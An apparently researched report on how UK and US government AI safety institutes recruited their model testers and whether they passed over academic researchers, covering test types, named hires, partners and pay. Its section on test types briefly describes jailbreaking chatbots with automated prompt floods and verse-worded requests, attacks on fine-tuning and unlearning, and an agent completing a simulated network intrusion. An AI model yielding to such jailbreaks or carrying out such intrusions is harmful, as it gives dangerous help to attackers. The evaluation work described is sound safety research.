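# Academic machine learning groups as a source of government AI testers

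## What does a government AI tester do, and which academics do similar work?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. The institutes focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their main work is evaluation, which means running structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. They report their findings to ministers, security agencies and the companies that built the models, but they do not license models and cannot block a release.

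University researchers were testing language software long before any government did, but many of the people who came to run the government tests were from AI companies and organisations founded out of worry about AI risk. Whether the government institutes overlooked academics who could already do the job depends first on what the job involves.

### Origins, names and budgets

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traced the British institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development surprised even the company heads. His government announced a taskforce on the most advanced models in April 2023, with an initial £100 million, renamed it in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November (Araujo,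 Fort and Guest, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024).

Ministers gave their reasons in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Most evaluation of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that made them, without a common standard, and nobody outside could verify the results. Ministers also argued that only governments could run tests touching on national security, because such tests require very sensitive knowledge. That second argument supports putting testers inside government, wherever they come from. Ministers complained that companies too often kept advanced AI out of academics' reach, and promised partnerships with universities. In the passage on staffing, they thanked companies and civil society organisations for offering to lend people, but did not mention universities.

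In February 2025 the government changed the name to the AI Security Institute, usually shortened to UK AISI. It reports funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. The autumn 2026 Budget added £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), but the Treasury did not state what period the money covers, so a new annual figure can't be calculated from it.

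The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) but left its duties largely unchanged, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. By November 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most of the record on its staffing predates that change and uses the name CAISI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its role is to be industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research on commercial systems.

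The two bodies differ most in funding. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill before Congress would raise that to $20 million, and its sponsor thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the British institute had more than three times as many staff. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) described the American centre as a division with no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research, although NIST still issues guidance under the new name. Its acting head is a former dean of engineering at Purdue University. Araujo and colleagues put the American centre's staff at around a dozen in 2024, so the British institute is a better place to look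 for patterns in who was hired.

Both institutes depend on the goodwill of developers. Much of their most sensitive work is pre-deployment testing, which means testing a model, by agreement with its developer, before it is released. Testers therefore have to finish by the release date. UK AISI evaluated 16 models in its first year, some of them already public.

### The kinds of test

Ilott and Leung wrote in *Our First Year*, when they were the British institute's director and chief technology officer, that "there is no one test which is *the* test." The institute's staff combine several methods, which require different kinds of people.

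The quickest kind of test is the automated question set. Testers put hundreds of questions to a model, and software scores the answers. A set is called a benchmark when its tasks and scoring rule are fixed so that models' results can be compared. To study crime, UK AISI and other parts of government wrote requests for technical help with offences, some openly harmful and some ambiguous. Staff reworded the requests to enlarge the set, ran it on a range of models, and had a language model sort each reply into one of three grades: substantial help, insubstantial help or refusal. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* acknowledges that the exercise covered only text and single exchanges, and tested only whether the model went along with the request.

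FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes the work behind a harder set, DualChem, which has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad ends. Experts chose the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. Scale AI, the company that built the set with the American centre, then ran about 30 frontier models on it. The models typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. The builders did not circulate the questions, because models learn widely distributed tests and then score well without having the underlying ability. This is one threat to construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. Building a question set therefore requires mainly task design and domain knowledge, plus enough software engineering to run it and enough statistics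 to compare the scores. Although a company built DualChem, a university group that makes benchmarks with chemists on its own campus would be familiar with every step.

Expert red-teaming is slower than automated testing. Specialists in a threat work through a scenario with the model and follow up whatever looks promising. The AI Security Institute adopted the method in cyber work because automated questions often missed the upper limit of what a model could do for a skilled attacker. Its teams pair security experts with AI experts and record, among other things, how little human help a model needs to finish a task. The pairing matters because a biologist with little practice in prompting may mistake a weak answer for the model's best, while an AI engineer may not notice that a fluent answer about biology is wrong. Some of this work also requires security clearance, because the expert needs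 secret information to recognise a dangerous answer.

An uplift study is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without AI help. Ilott and Leung liken it to a randomised controlled trial. In the basic design, researchers randomly assign participants to two groups, one that has the model and one that has only the internet. Graders mark both groups' work against a rubric written by subject experts, and the uplift is the difference between the two average scores. The participants represent the people of concern, so they may be complete novices or computer science undergraduates. UK AISI also runs laboratory studies of persuasion and deception. In one, a "detective" tries to work out a chat partner's gender while the partner either lies or tells the truth, and an AI can play either part. These studies require experimental design, the recruitment and care of human subjects,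 and statistics, but much less machine learning than the other tests.

Safeguard tests measure how easily someone can get round the protections on a model. A New York Times reporter watched four UK AISI staff get dangerous instructions out of a chatbot that had at first refused, using an algorithm that sent it thousands of prompts. The same team broke the protections on a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours. The institute also attacks the services that let customers retrain a model, and methods for making a model "unlearn" harmful knowledge. The work is adversarial machine learning with a good deal of software engineering. The institute presents some of it as academic research, such as AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious requests to AI agents, which it presented at ICLR 2025, one of the main machine learning conferences. It also uses AgentHarm to test models before deployment, and keeps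 some of the tasks private for that purpose.

In an agent evaluation, the model uses tools over many steps to finish a task, instead of answering one question. To study whether a model could copy itself across the internet, UK AISI's staff broke that ability into component abilities, drew a diagram of which depended on which, and wrote 50 tasks to cover them. Testers often have to build imitation websites and networks for such tasks. Agent evaluations depend on software engineering more than any other test, because a fault in the imitation server looks just like a failure of the model. Someone also has to read the record of what the model did. Sayash Kapoor, an incoming assistant professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that checking only whether an agent had booked the right flight could miss a huge mistake along the way.

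All of these tests require two skills. The first is elicitation, which means prompting a model, giving it tools or training it so that a test shows its full ability. Without elicitation, a government may wrongly conclude that a model cannot do something. UK AISI has a team that writes prompts, builds tools and agent software, and retrains models where it has the access. The team adapts all of this to each new model within the time the developer allows.

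The other is statistics, because long tests are expensive and testers can repeat them only a few times. A separate team that checks the institute's own claims has been exploring hierarchical Bayesian models, which pool information across related tasks and related AI models. If an AI model has attempted a task only five times, its results on similar tasks then make the estimate for that task somewhat more certain.

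### A simulated network attack, from start to finish

In April 2026 UK AISI published test results for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had held back from general release because of its skill at finding security flaws. One of the tests, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's computer network, illustrates which kinds of experts a testing team needs.

The institute's security specialists first work with the National Cyber Security Centre to identify attacks that could do serious harm and define the capabilities a model would need to carry them out. Engineers then build a network of virtual machines with planted weaknesses and divide the route through it into steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones, so a run that stalls halfway can still be scored. Someone with experience of real intrusions also has to judge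 how hard the whole attack is. The institute estimates that it would take a human 20 hours, but when it published its research agenda, it still listed comparison with human baselines among its plans for cyber work.

Other testers set up the agent. In the original version of the test, the model worked in a simple loop of reasoning, issuing a command and reading the result. It had standard security tools, and software condensed the earlier part of the record when it grew too long. The testers must also limit how much the model may "think", measured in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The limit for Mythos Preview was 100 million tokens per attempt. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the paper behind the test, found that performance rose log-linearly with computing effort. Each tenfold increase in tokens brought roughly the same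 further progress, and the researchers saw no plateau, so a tester who allowed a tenth as many tokens would have reported a weaker model.

According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to finish it at all. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A statistician would add that three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 11% to about 60%, on a standard 95% interval. The AI Security Institute later tested a newer version of the same model, which finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and the interval for that result (31% to 83%) overlaps heavily with the first. The count of completed attacks alone would not establish that the newer version was better. The improvement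 is more believable because the newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial plant in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had managed before.

Security specialists are also needed to interpret the results. In April the model failed the industrial test, but it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The staff could not tell how well it would have attacked the industrial equipment, so they did not conclude that it was weak at such attacks. The model did succeed against a simulated company, but the company had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The staff therefore concluded only that it could attack small, poorly defended systems to which it already had access.

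The results came out six days after Anthropic announced the model. Much of the work that made this possible, especially the network, was finished beforehand, and a university security group could have built the network on an academic timetable. But the last stage required early access to the model and people who could drop everything else for a week.

### Which academics have these skills

The AI Security Institute says it has hired from machine learning, engineering, AI safety and governance, cybersecurity, biology and the social sciences. Natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, is not listed, but this may mean little because most people now count it as part of machine learning. The rough matches below between tests and academic specialisms are based on the skills each test requires.

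| Test | Skills it needs most | Nearest academic groups |
|---|---|---|
| Automated question set | Task design, domain knowledge, statistics | Natural language processing |
| Expert red-teaming | Domain knowledge, elicitation, handling of secret material | Computer security; biology and chemistry |
| Uplift study | Experimental design, statistics, domain knowledge | Behavioural science |
| Safeguard test | Adversarial machine learning, software engineering, elicitation | Machine learning; computer security |
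| Agent evaluation | Software engineering, elicitation, task design | Computer security for simulated networks; machine learning and natural language processing for agents |

Natural language processing groups do the work closest to the popular idea of AI testing. They write tasks, organise people to label the answers, debate scoring rules, and question whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests. This experience applies directly to writing question sets and designing tasks for agent evaluations. Their training prepares them less well for building a realistic computer network or judging a chemistry answer. Their work also overlaps with elicitation. UK AISI uses DSPy, among other methods, which is software from Stanford's natural language processing group that improves prompts automatically.

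Machine learning groups know how to train, retrain and attack models, so their nearest counterparts in government are the safeguards and elicitation teams. Academics still find vulnerabilities in commercial models from outside. The New York Times mentions a group in Italy that got bomb-related instructions from a model by writing the request in verse. Computer security groups know how attackers behave and have experience building systems for people to break into. They were arguably the most relevant academics for the 32-step test, and someone who looked only at language researchers would have missed them.

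Behavioural scientists are the most straightforward match. Psychologists and some economists and political scientists routinely run randomised experiments on people, and an uplift study is such an experiment with an AI model as the treatment. The hard part is the tasks, which someone else has to design if they involve hacking or pathogens.

No academic specialism trains people to handle secret material. Some academics hold security clearances and advise defence agencies, but this skill depends on the person and the employer. Recruits from AI companies do not arrive with it either, so it cannot explain a preference for one group over the other.

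A core hire is someone an institute employs to lead, design or run its tests. Advisers, grant holders and consortium members are not core hires. For example, Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known academics in machine learning, is not a core hire because he sits on UK AISI's advisory board and does not run its tests. A professor who takes a government post while keeping a university one, perhaps on loan for two years, has a dual appointment and counts as a core hire if the government post involves leading, designing or running tests.

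The safety community consists of researchers and organisations whose work began from concern about severe risks from advanced AI. Its members work in charities, companies and universities. A doctoral student who joined a computer science department to study how people might lose control of AI systems is both an academic and a member of the safety community. If an institute hires her, a count that treats the two groups as separate will misclassify her. The claim that the institutes passed over academics is therefore clearest when applied to university researchers outside that community, who came to testing through work on language, security or experiments on people. The practical question is whether an institute could have got the same tests from these researchers, at similar quality and speed, as from the people it recruited.

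## Whom did the first institutes hire, and how did they choose?

Academics were well represented among the British institute's leaders from the start. In early 2024, two of its three research directors held posts at Oxford. The American institute had two people from universities among its first seven leaders, but neither's job involved running tests. As far as public announcements show, neither institute put a university specialist in natural language processing or benchmark design in charge of testing. The shortage was therefore of these specialists rather than of academics in general, and the institutes' recruiting methods may be one reason for it.

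### The British recruits

When Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, arrived in June 2023 to chair the taskforce that became the British institute, its parent department employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar. Rajkumar had paused his PhD in April to advise the secretary of state, Michelle Donelan. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024), he said on leaving that he had spent two years creating the institute, the AI summit and a national computing resource. He helped choose the core hires but does not count as one because his post was advisory.

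The first two senior researchers came from universities. In September 2023, in Hogarth's first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced that Yarin Gal would be its research director and that David Krueger would help plan the research programme before the November summit. Gal led a machine learning group at Oxford and kept his post there. Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, also belonged to the safety community, since his group worked on deep learning and on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended.

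The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) named two more recruits in its second report, published in October. Jade Leung had led OpenAI's work on the governance of very advanced AI and had earlier written a doctoral thesis at Oxford on a similar subject. Rumman Chowdhury ran Humane Intelligence and held a fellowship at Harvard. She had led efforts for that year's largest public exercise in attacking generative AI, at the hacker convention DEF CON. Her job at the Taskforce was partly to develop evaluations of AI's effects on society. Of the named recruits, she had the background closest to that of an academic evaluation group, though she did not come from one.

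In February 2024, Hogarth announced the last two research directors (*AI Safety Institute*, 2024). Geoffrey Irving came from Google DeepMind, where he had led a safety team, and had earlier led another at OpenAI. Chris Summerfield, who came in to lead the work on society, was a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford and had worked with DeepMind since it was a small start-up. Hogarth also announced that Krueger and Chowdhury were leaving. Krueger was returning to academia and to advocacy on AI safety. Chowdhury, who had been a research director for about three months, would collaborate in other ways, partly so that she could continue her other projects.

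### The American leaders

In February 2024 the Commerce Department named Elizabeth Kelly as director of the American institute and Elham Tabassi, from NIST, as chief technology officer. It added five more people in April. The department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* describes each of the five jobs, and only Paul Christiano's included designing and conducting tests. Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and had started the evaluation project that became METR. Before that he ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI.

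The two university recruits did other work. Adam Russell, who became chief vision officer, directed the AI division of the Information Sciences Institute at the University of Southern California. His doctorate is in social anthropology, and he had spent more than a decade in government, largely running research programmes for defence and intelligence agencies. Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, took public service leave to advise the institute and deal with civil society organisations, so the institute could evidently borrow a professor when it wanted one. The remaining two of the five, an operations chief and a head of international engagement, came from other parts of the federal government.

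### Sorting the names

The table covers the seven British recruits and the four senior figures from the American institute whose work or background relates to testing. The column on safety-community ties is based on the institutes' own descriptions of each person, so someone marked "none stated" may still have had ties.

| Recruit | Came from | Specialism | Safety-community ties | Led, designed or ran tests? |
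|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Doctoral study | Frontier AI research | None stated | No, policy adviser |
| Yarin Gal | Oxford | Machine learning | None stated | Yes |
| David Krueger | Cambridge | Deep learning, alignment | Yes | In part, planned research |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | AI governance | Yes | Yes |
| Rumman Chowdhury | Humane Intelligence | Social harms of AI | None stated | Yes, briefly |
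| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind | Alignment | Yes | Yes |
| Chris Summerfield | Oxford | Cognitive neuroscience | None stated | Yes |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment Research Center | Alignment, evaluation | Yes | Yes |
| Adam Russell | University of Southern California | Social science of AI | None stated | No |
| Rob Reich | Stanford | Political science, ethics | None stated | No |
| Elham Tabassi | NIST | Measurement, standards | None stated | Unclear |

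Seven of the eleven were core hires, if Krueger's planning work counts. Three of those seven came from universities, so the claim that academics were rarely core hires is wrong for the most senior posts. It is much more accurate for the United States, where the only clear core hire came from the safety community. Four of the seven had ties to that community, including Krueger, who also came from a university.

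Only Gal and Summerfield were academics without stated safety ties, and neither was best known for evaluating language models. The institute did have people who understood these models. Irving had worked on them for years, and Hogarth's list of recent publications by the institute's researchers and partners included a paper on how they fail to generalise. But the senior people with this expertise had gained it mostly in companies.

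Seven leaders are a small sample from which to infer a hiring policy. If university specialists in language and evaluation made up a fifth of all suitable candidates, and the institutes picked seven people at random, they would still have picked none of these specialists about one time in five (0.8 to the seventh power is 0.21). The specialists would have had to make up more than a third of the candidates for their absence to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The institutes may have neglected this group, but chance explains the list of leaders nearly as well.

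### The people below the directors

Ordinary research staff run most of the tests, so they matter more than directors, but far less is public about them. The Taskforce's first report listed five organisations that members of its early team had "experience from." DeepMind and Microsoft are companies, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety are AI safety non-profits, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI is a safety research group at the University of California, Berkeley. If the list is representative, the Taskforce hired academics who were already worried about severe risks, and few or none of its first staff came from university groups without that concern. The list may not be representative, because Hogarth did not claim to name every organisation the staff came from, and "experience from" could mean anything from a summer placement to a career.

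The team grew quickly. It had 14 researchers during the Taskforce period, according to a parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*. Hogarth counted 23 technical researchers in February 2024, and the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* listed more than 30 that May. By 2026 the team had over 100 technical staff.

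Some of the junior staff came more or less directly from universities. Herbie Bradley, a doctoral student in engineering at Cambridge, says on his website that he helped build the team and did research on evaluations from summer 2023 to October 2024. The New York Times reported that Xander Davies, who leads the red team, is a 25-year-old computer scientist who went to Harvard and chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. A count by last employer could list both men as coming from universities, although neither had run an academic research group. It may be typical that people early in their careers joined while established professors stayed at their universities, but two examples are too few to establish that.

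Neither government has published a breakdown of its testers by background. The AI Security Institute's *About* page describes its technical staff as coming from "leading industry, academic and nonprofit labs." Its advertisement for a *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* post lists alumni of Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and "top universities" among the staff, which could include anyone with a good degree. The New York Times listed intelligence agencies, academia and technology companies as sources of staff, while TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) mentioned only that the institute had "poached big-name researchers" from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. None of these descriptions shows how many testers came from academia.

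The best official record is partial. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates government hiring, publishes the names of some well-paid staff whom departments appoint without the usual open competition. Its *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 people at the British institute. Seven have job titles in software or research engineering, and three in research or data science. The other five are two heads of teams, a security chief, a programme manager and someone who handles technical engagement. The list omits previous employers, but the titles suggest that the institute was trying at least as hard to hire engineers as scientists, which would favour company staff over most university groups.

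All 15 have temporary 24-month posts, and none is on secondment (a loan from another employer). On the same list, the Foreign Office has four professors on 24-month secondments as senior research fellows. The civil service could therefore borrow professors at this level, but the AI institute did not do so for anyone on the list in that period.

In *Response*, an answer to a freedom of information request about summer 2024, the department withheld the names of appointees below that pay level, including technical staff at the institute, because it treated them as personal data. Any count of named people therefore leans towards leaders and people with public profiles. Even a complete staff list would not show whether the institute passed over language researchers. That would require figures for how many applied, how many got offers and how many declined, and none are public.

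### Hiring against the clock

Hogarth and Rajkumar began hiring in July 2023, with an international summit due on 1 and 2 November. The team's first progress report appeared after 11 weeks of work, eight weeks before the summit. On the summit's opening day, the team was to give 10-minute demonstrations of risks from misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Such a timetable favours people who can start within weeks and already know how to show unwanted model behaviour to an audience, and it makes hiring harder for anyone who has a term's teaching to hand over.

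Haste also makes personal contacts more valuable. After a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area that autumn, Hogarth thanked AI researchers who had been "telling their network to join" and others who had used their goodwill with company leaders to help the Taskforce. He recalled a potential recruit warning him in July 2023 that he might get some good people but perhaps never "someone like Geoffrey Irving." Irving was a leading safety researcher at a company, and the anecdote suggests that the approval of researchers like him mattered to the people Hogarth was trying to hire. A prominent professor of computational linguistics would probably not have attracted them as much.

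The Taskforce hired through friends, but it also recruited publicly. It had an open form for expressions of interest and advertised on LinkedIn for senior research engineers and senior software engineers. In its first report, it said it was especially keen on AI researchers interested in technical risk assessments of frontier models. An academic who studied how language models fail could have applied, but she might also have seen the two advertisements for engineers and concluded that the Taskforce wanted somebody else.

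Later vacancies also circulated in the AI safety community. *Jobs at the AI Safety Institute*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shared news of more than 20 openings. The forum serves a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has long treated AI risk as a priority. The post reads like a recommendation from a forum reader rather than an official notice. In *Joseph Bloom's Shortform*, Bloom, who leads a team at the institute, recruited more directly by inviting applications on an online forum popular with safety researchers. Such posts exclude nobody, but they meant that members of the safety community could hear of a job, and have a respected acquaintance vouch for it, without looking at a government website.

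The deadline cannot fully explain this pattern, which continued after the deadline had passed. In spring 2026 the AI Safety Institute's advertisement for a *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations* described a recruiting team that seeks out researchers and engineers from frontier companies, builders from start-ups and "outstanding professionals from other sectors." The deputy director would also oversee the institute's presence at conferences and in the safety community. The advertisement does not mention university researchers, though they may come under the "other sectors" and many of them attend the conferences.

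### Years of frontier AI experience

Hogarth said in the first report that the government should judge its technical capacity by adding up its researchers' years of experience at the frontier of AI. The total was 3 years when he arrived, all of them Rajkumar's, and more than 50 after 11 weeks. It was 150 by the end of October, Hogarth reported in *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), and 168 in January 2024. By then he was calling it the "core KPI," or key performance indicator. The fourth report, in May 2024, gave the number of researchers but not their total experience.

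The measure is a sum, so every hire raises it, and experienced hires raise it most. A researcher with ten years in machine learning adds as much as five with two years each. Unless the Taskforce adjusted for hours, someone working two days a week also adds as much as a full-time employee with the same experience. A minister would have quickly seen from it that the government no longer depended on one person who had paused his PhD.

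The total is a very incomplete guide to testing ability. A biologist who had never trained a model would presumably add nothing to it, even though a biological uplift study needs a biologist to write its tasks. The same goes for a specialist in network intrusions or in experiments on human subjects. The total also doesn't show whether the team's members can cover all the necessary jobs or can all do only the same one.

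The reports don't define "frontier AI experience," so it is unclear how the measure treats a university language researcher. If the term means work on the largest models, a professor with 20 years of work on language tests might score zero, because few universities could build such models or study their internals. If it means machine learning research in general, she scores 20. The published totals fit the wider meaning better. If the 23 technical researchers of early 2024 accounted for all 168 years, they averaged a little over seven years each. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that drew wide attention to large language models, was less than four years old at the time, so at least about half of the total must have been experience from before the models that government testers now worry about.

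So the measure probably disadvantaged academics less than its name suggests. Hogarth used it to report progress, and nothing in the reports indicates that recruiters scored applicants by it. The institute also hired Summerfield, whose decades in neuroscience would have added little to the total. The measure may still have affected hiring indirectly, because managers who must report one number every few months have a reason to prefer recruits who raise it. It would have given them no reason to look for people who could tell whether a test measured the right thing.

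### The first partners

The Taskforce also worked through outside organisations, and here the absence of universities is complete. By the end of October 2023 it had 11 partners:

- ARC Evals, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and Apollo Research, which belong to the safety community;
- Advai, Faculty, Gryphon Scientific and Trail of Bits, which are companies;
- RAND, the Collective Intelligence Project and OpenMined, which are non-profits of other kinds.

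None of these organisations is a university group. The University of Bristol's role in the Taskforce's plans was to host a new supercomputer. By February 2024 the network had grown to more than 20 organisations. Hogarth named three of the newcomers, Fuzzy Labs, Pattern Labs and FutureHouse, none of which was a university.

Partners, staff and advisers overlapped considerably. Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety were partners and also supplied experienced people to the first team. Christiano, who had started ARC Evals, sat on the Taskforce's advisory board months before the American institute hired him. The two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project joined on secondment. An organisation with friends inside could easily become a partner and then see its staff join the team. A university language group lacked these connections unless it happened to know Gal or Krueger.

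Personal contacts do not fully explain the list, however. ARC Evals had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release, which almost no university group had done in 2023. Trail of Bits brought a specialist in evaluating safety-critical software who had led the safety evaluation of an OpenAI coding model. Someone with no contacts in the field who looked only for relevant experience would have picked at least some of the same names. The evidence that the Taskforce chose partners through its networks is strongest for the list as a whole, which had room among its eleven partners for a university group that builds benchmarks but did not include one.

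### Hiring outside open competition

British civil service jobs normally go to the winner of an open competition. In 2024 the institute asked for a faster method, as the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes. The people the institute wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying. The Commission agreed to "class approvals," which let the institute fill a number of posts of a certain kind without asking permission for each person. In return, the institute had to give candidates several technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on whom it had appointed. The Commission later enlarged the scheme and extended it to other organisations.

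The department justified the exception by citing urgency and a need for skills that "could not be found across government." That claim compares recruits with existing civil servants, so it doesn't show whether universities had the same skills. There is little evidence that the exception served to keep academics out, because a fast process could help them too. According to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, practices such as name-blind applications and standard interview panels can hide rare technical talent. These practices would also hide a professor's reputation.

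A job filled under an exception may still have been advertised. The AI Security Institute invites applications for technical posts on its *Careers* page. Applicants usually submit a CV and short statement, then have a technical interview and a take-home coding test, followed by two to four more interviews. The institute considers experience with large language models helpful for most technical posts, but says some of its most valuable hires have other expertise, such as cybersecurity. The coding test may be the hardest stage for senior academics, since many professors direct research and leave the programming to their students.

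The AI Security Institute's recent advertisements treat academic achievements as an advantage. For its *Research Scientist* post, it accepts peer-reviewed publications as evidence of excellence, alongside technical reports and similar work. In another advertisement, it writes that its red team typically recognises research scientists by a strong publication record. A university language researcher would easily meet these conditions. If selection kept such people out, whom the recruiters knew and approached mattered more than the formal criteria. Hogarth, however, blamed pay and the prestige of working at the top companies for what he called his hardest problem, persuading leading researchers to join.

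### The dispute over Paul Christiano

The American institute's choice of its chief tester caused a public row before the department announced it. In March 2024 VentureBeat, citing at least two anonymous sources, reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over Christiano's expected appointment. One source alleged that the department had rushed him through the hiring process without telling staff, and the order reportedly came directly from the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. The objectors feared that his links to effective altruism and to longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future, would damage the institute's objectivity.

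Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists defended the choice of Christiano. He told VentureBeat that President Biden's executive order on AI had given NIST tasks concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for which Christiano was "extremely qualified," and that the order's tight deadlines required quick hiring. After the announcement, Axios published praise from Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The department had given Axios the news exclusively, so the praise was probably part of the launch. But Christiano did have relevant experience, having run a technical team at OpenAI and started one of the few organisations that tested frontier models for dangerous abilities.

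Kaushik also said he understood why NIST's scientists were uneasy, since an agency used to methodical measurement was now trying to evaluate hypothetical risks from general-purpose models. He hoped the institute would employ the best measurement scientists and build on NIST's strengths.

No one has publicly confirmed a resignation over the appointment, and Christiano took the job. Staff may have threatened to leave and then stayed, or the sources may have exaggerated. The claim that Raimondo chose him personally also rests on anonymous sources. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how the department selected him. It also doesn't show that a university candidate lost out, since the scientists who complained already worked in government. Their complaint does suggest that some measurement specialists thought shared concern about extreme risk was being treated as a reason to hire someone,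 when the reason should have been skill in measurement.

### Staffing in 2026

Several of the people who set up the British tests have since left or announced that they will. Irving, who had become chief scientist, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he would be leaving soon. He says he is moving back to the Bay Area for family reasons, plans to start a non-profit there for alignment research, and will continue to advise the institute. He also invites experienced researchers to contact him about taking over his job, so personal contacts are still one route to being hired. Gal's position is less clear, because the AI Security Institute's careers page calls him a research director but its About page names only Irving and Summerfield as research leaders.

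The management has moved closer to the security services. Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, took over as interim director from Oliver Ilott. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* adds that Leung had become the prime minister's AI adviser alongside her post as chief technology officer. The spring 2026 advertisement for the head of talent put the total staff at about 250. The New York Times reported roughly 100 employees, which matches the number of technical staff, so the larger figure probably includes policy and operations.

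The AI Security Institute's *Director* advertisement of June 2026 invited open applications for someone to lead the institute jointly with a chief research officer.

The AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer* advertisement requires a significant body of original research in frontier AI and experience leading large technical or scientific programmes. A professor or a company's head of research could meet both conditions, but the term "frontier AI" again favours people who have worked on the largest models, few of whom are in universities.

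The American centre has had a more turbulent year. In April 2026 the Commerce Department dropped Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as its choice for director. In The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), a spokesman praised the scientific leadership of Burns's replacement, Chris Fall. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* summarises a Washington Post report that Burns was dropped after the White House realised where he used to work. Fall came from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. He resigned after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The department then made Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, acting head of the centre as well, as Morris reported in *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*. Raman, the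 former Purdue dean, is an academic engineer, but he got the job because he already ran the parent agency.

New recruits at the US institute have also had less job security than their British counterparts. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025) recounts that on the first day of the second Trump administration, the government's personnel office suggested that agencies consider dismissing staff still on probation. Those staff include newly hired career civil servants, and the institute was then little more than a year old. A professor considering leaving a permanent post to join would have had reason to hesitate.

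The centre still tests models, including GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It has also asked for outside help, and NIST's page *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists several ways to take part, including federal employment and guest researcher arrangements. A guest researcher could in principle keep a university job while working on government tests, but NIST has not published how many guest researchers have joined or where they came from.

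## Did low pay keep academics out?

Government testing jobs pay far less than the leading AI companies but usually more than British universities. In the United States, they pay about as much as an assistant professorship but less than a full professorship. Low pay is therefore a good explanation for the institutes' trouble hiring company researchers, but not for a shortage of academics. It may still have mattered to academics indirectly, because it affected who applied and how the institutes tried to attract people.

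### The complaint about pay

In October 2023 Hogarth wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's second report that pay for machine learning researchers had "ballooned" in recent years, and added, "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission." His remark about pay describes AI companies, not university lecturers.

Seven weeks earlier, in TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023), he had been more positive, saying that neither his budget nor competition from big technology companies had been a barrier to attracting talent. Researchers were willing to take "a real pay cut", he said, and a community of them had been waiting for a chance to do this kind of public service. The two statements could both be true if the first recruits came from that community and later ones needed more persuading. Hogarth may also have made recruitment sound easier than it was because he was speaking to a magazine.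 Both statements are about people who could earn more elsewhere, which is true of some academics but not of most.

### What the British institute pays

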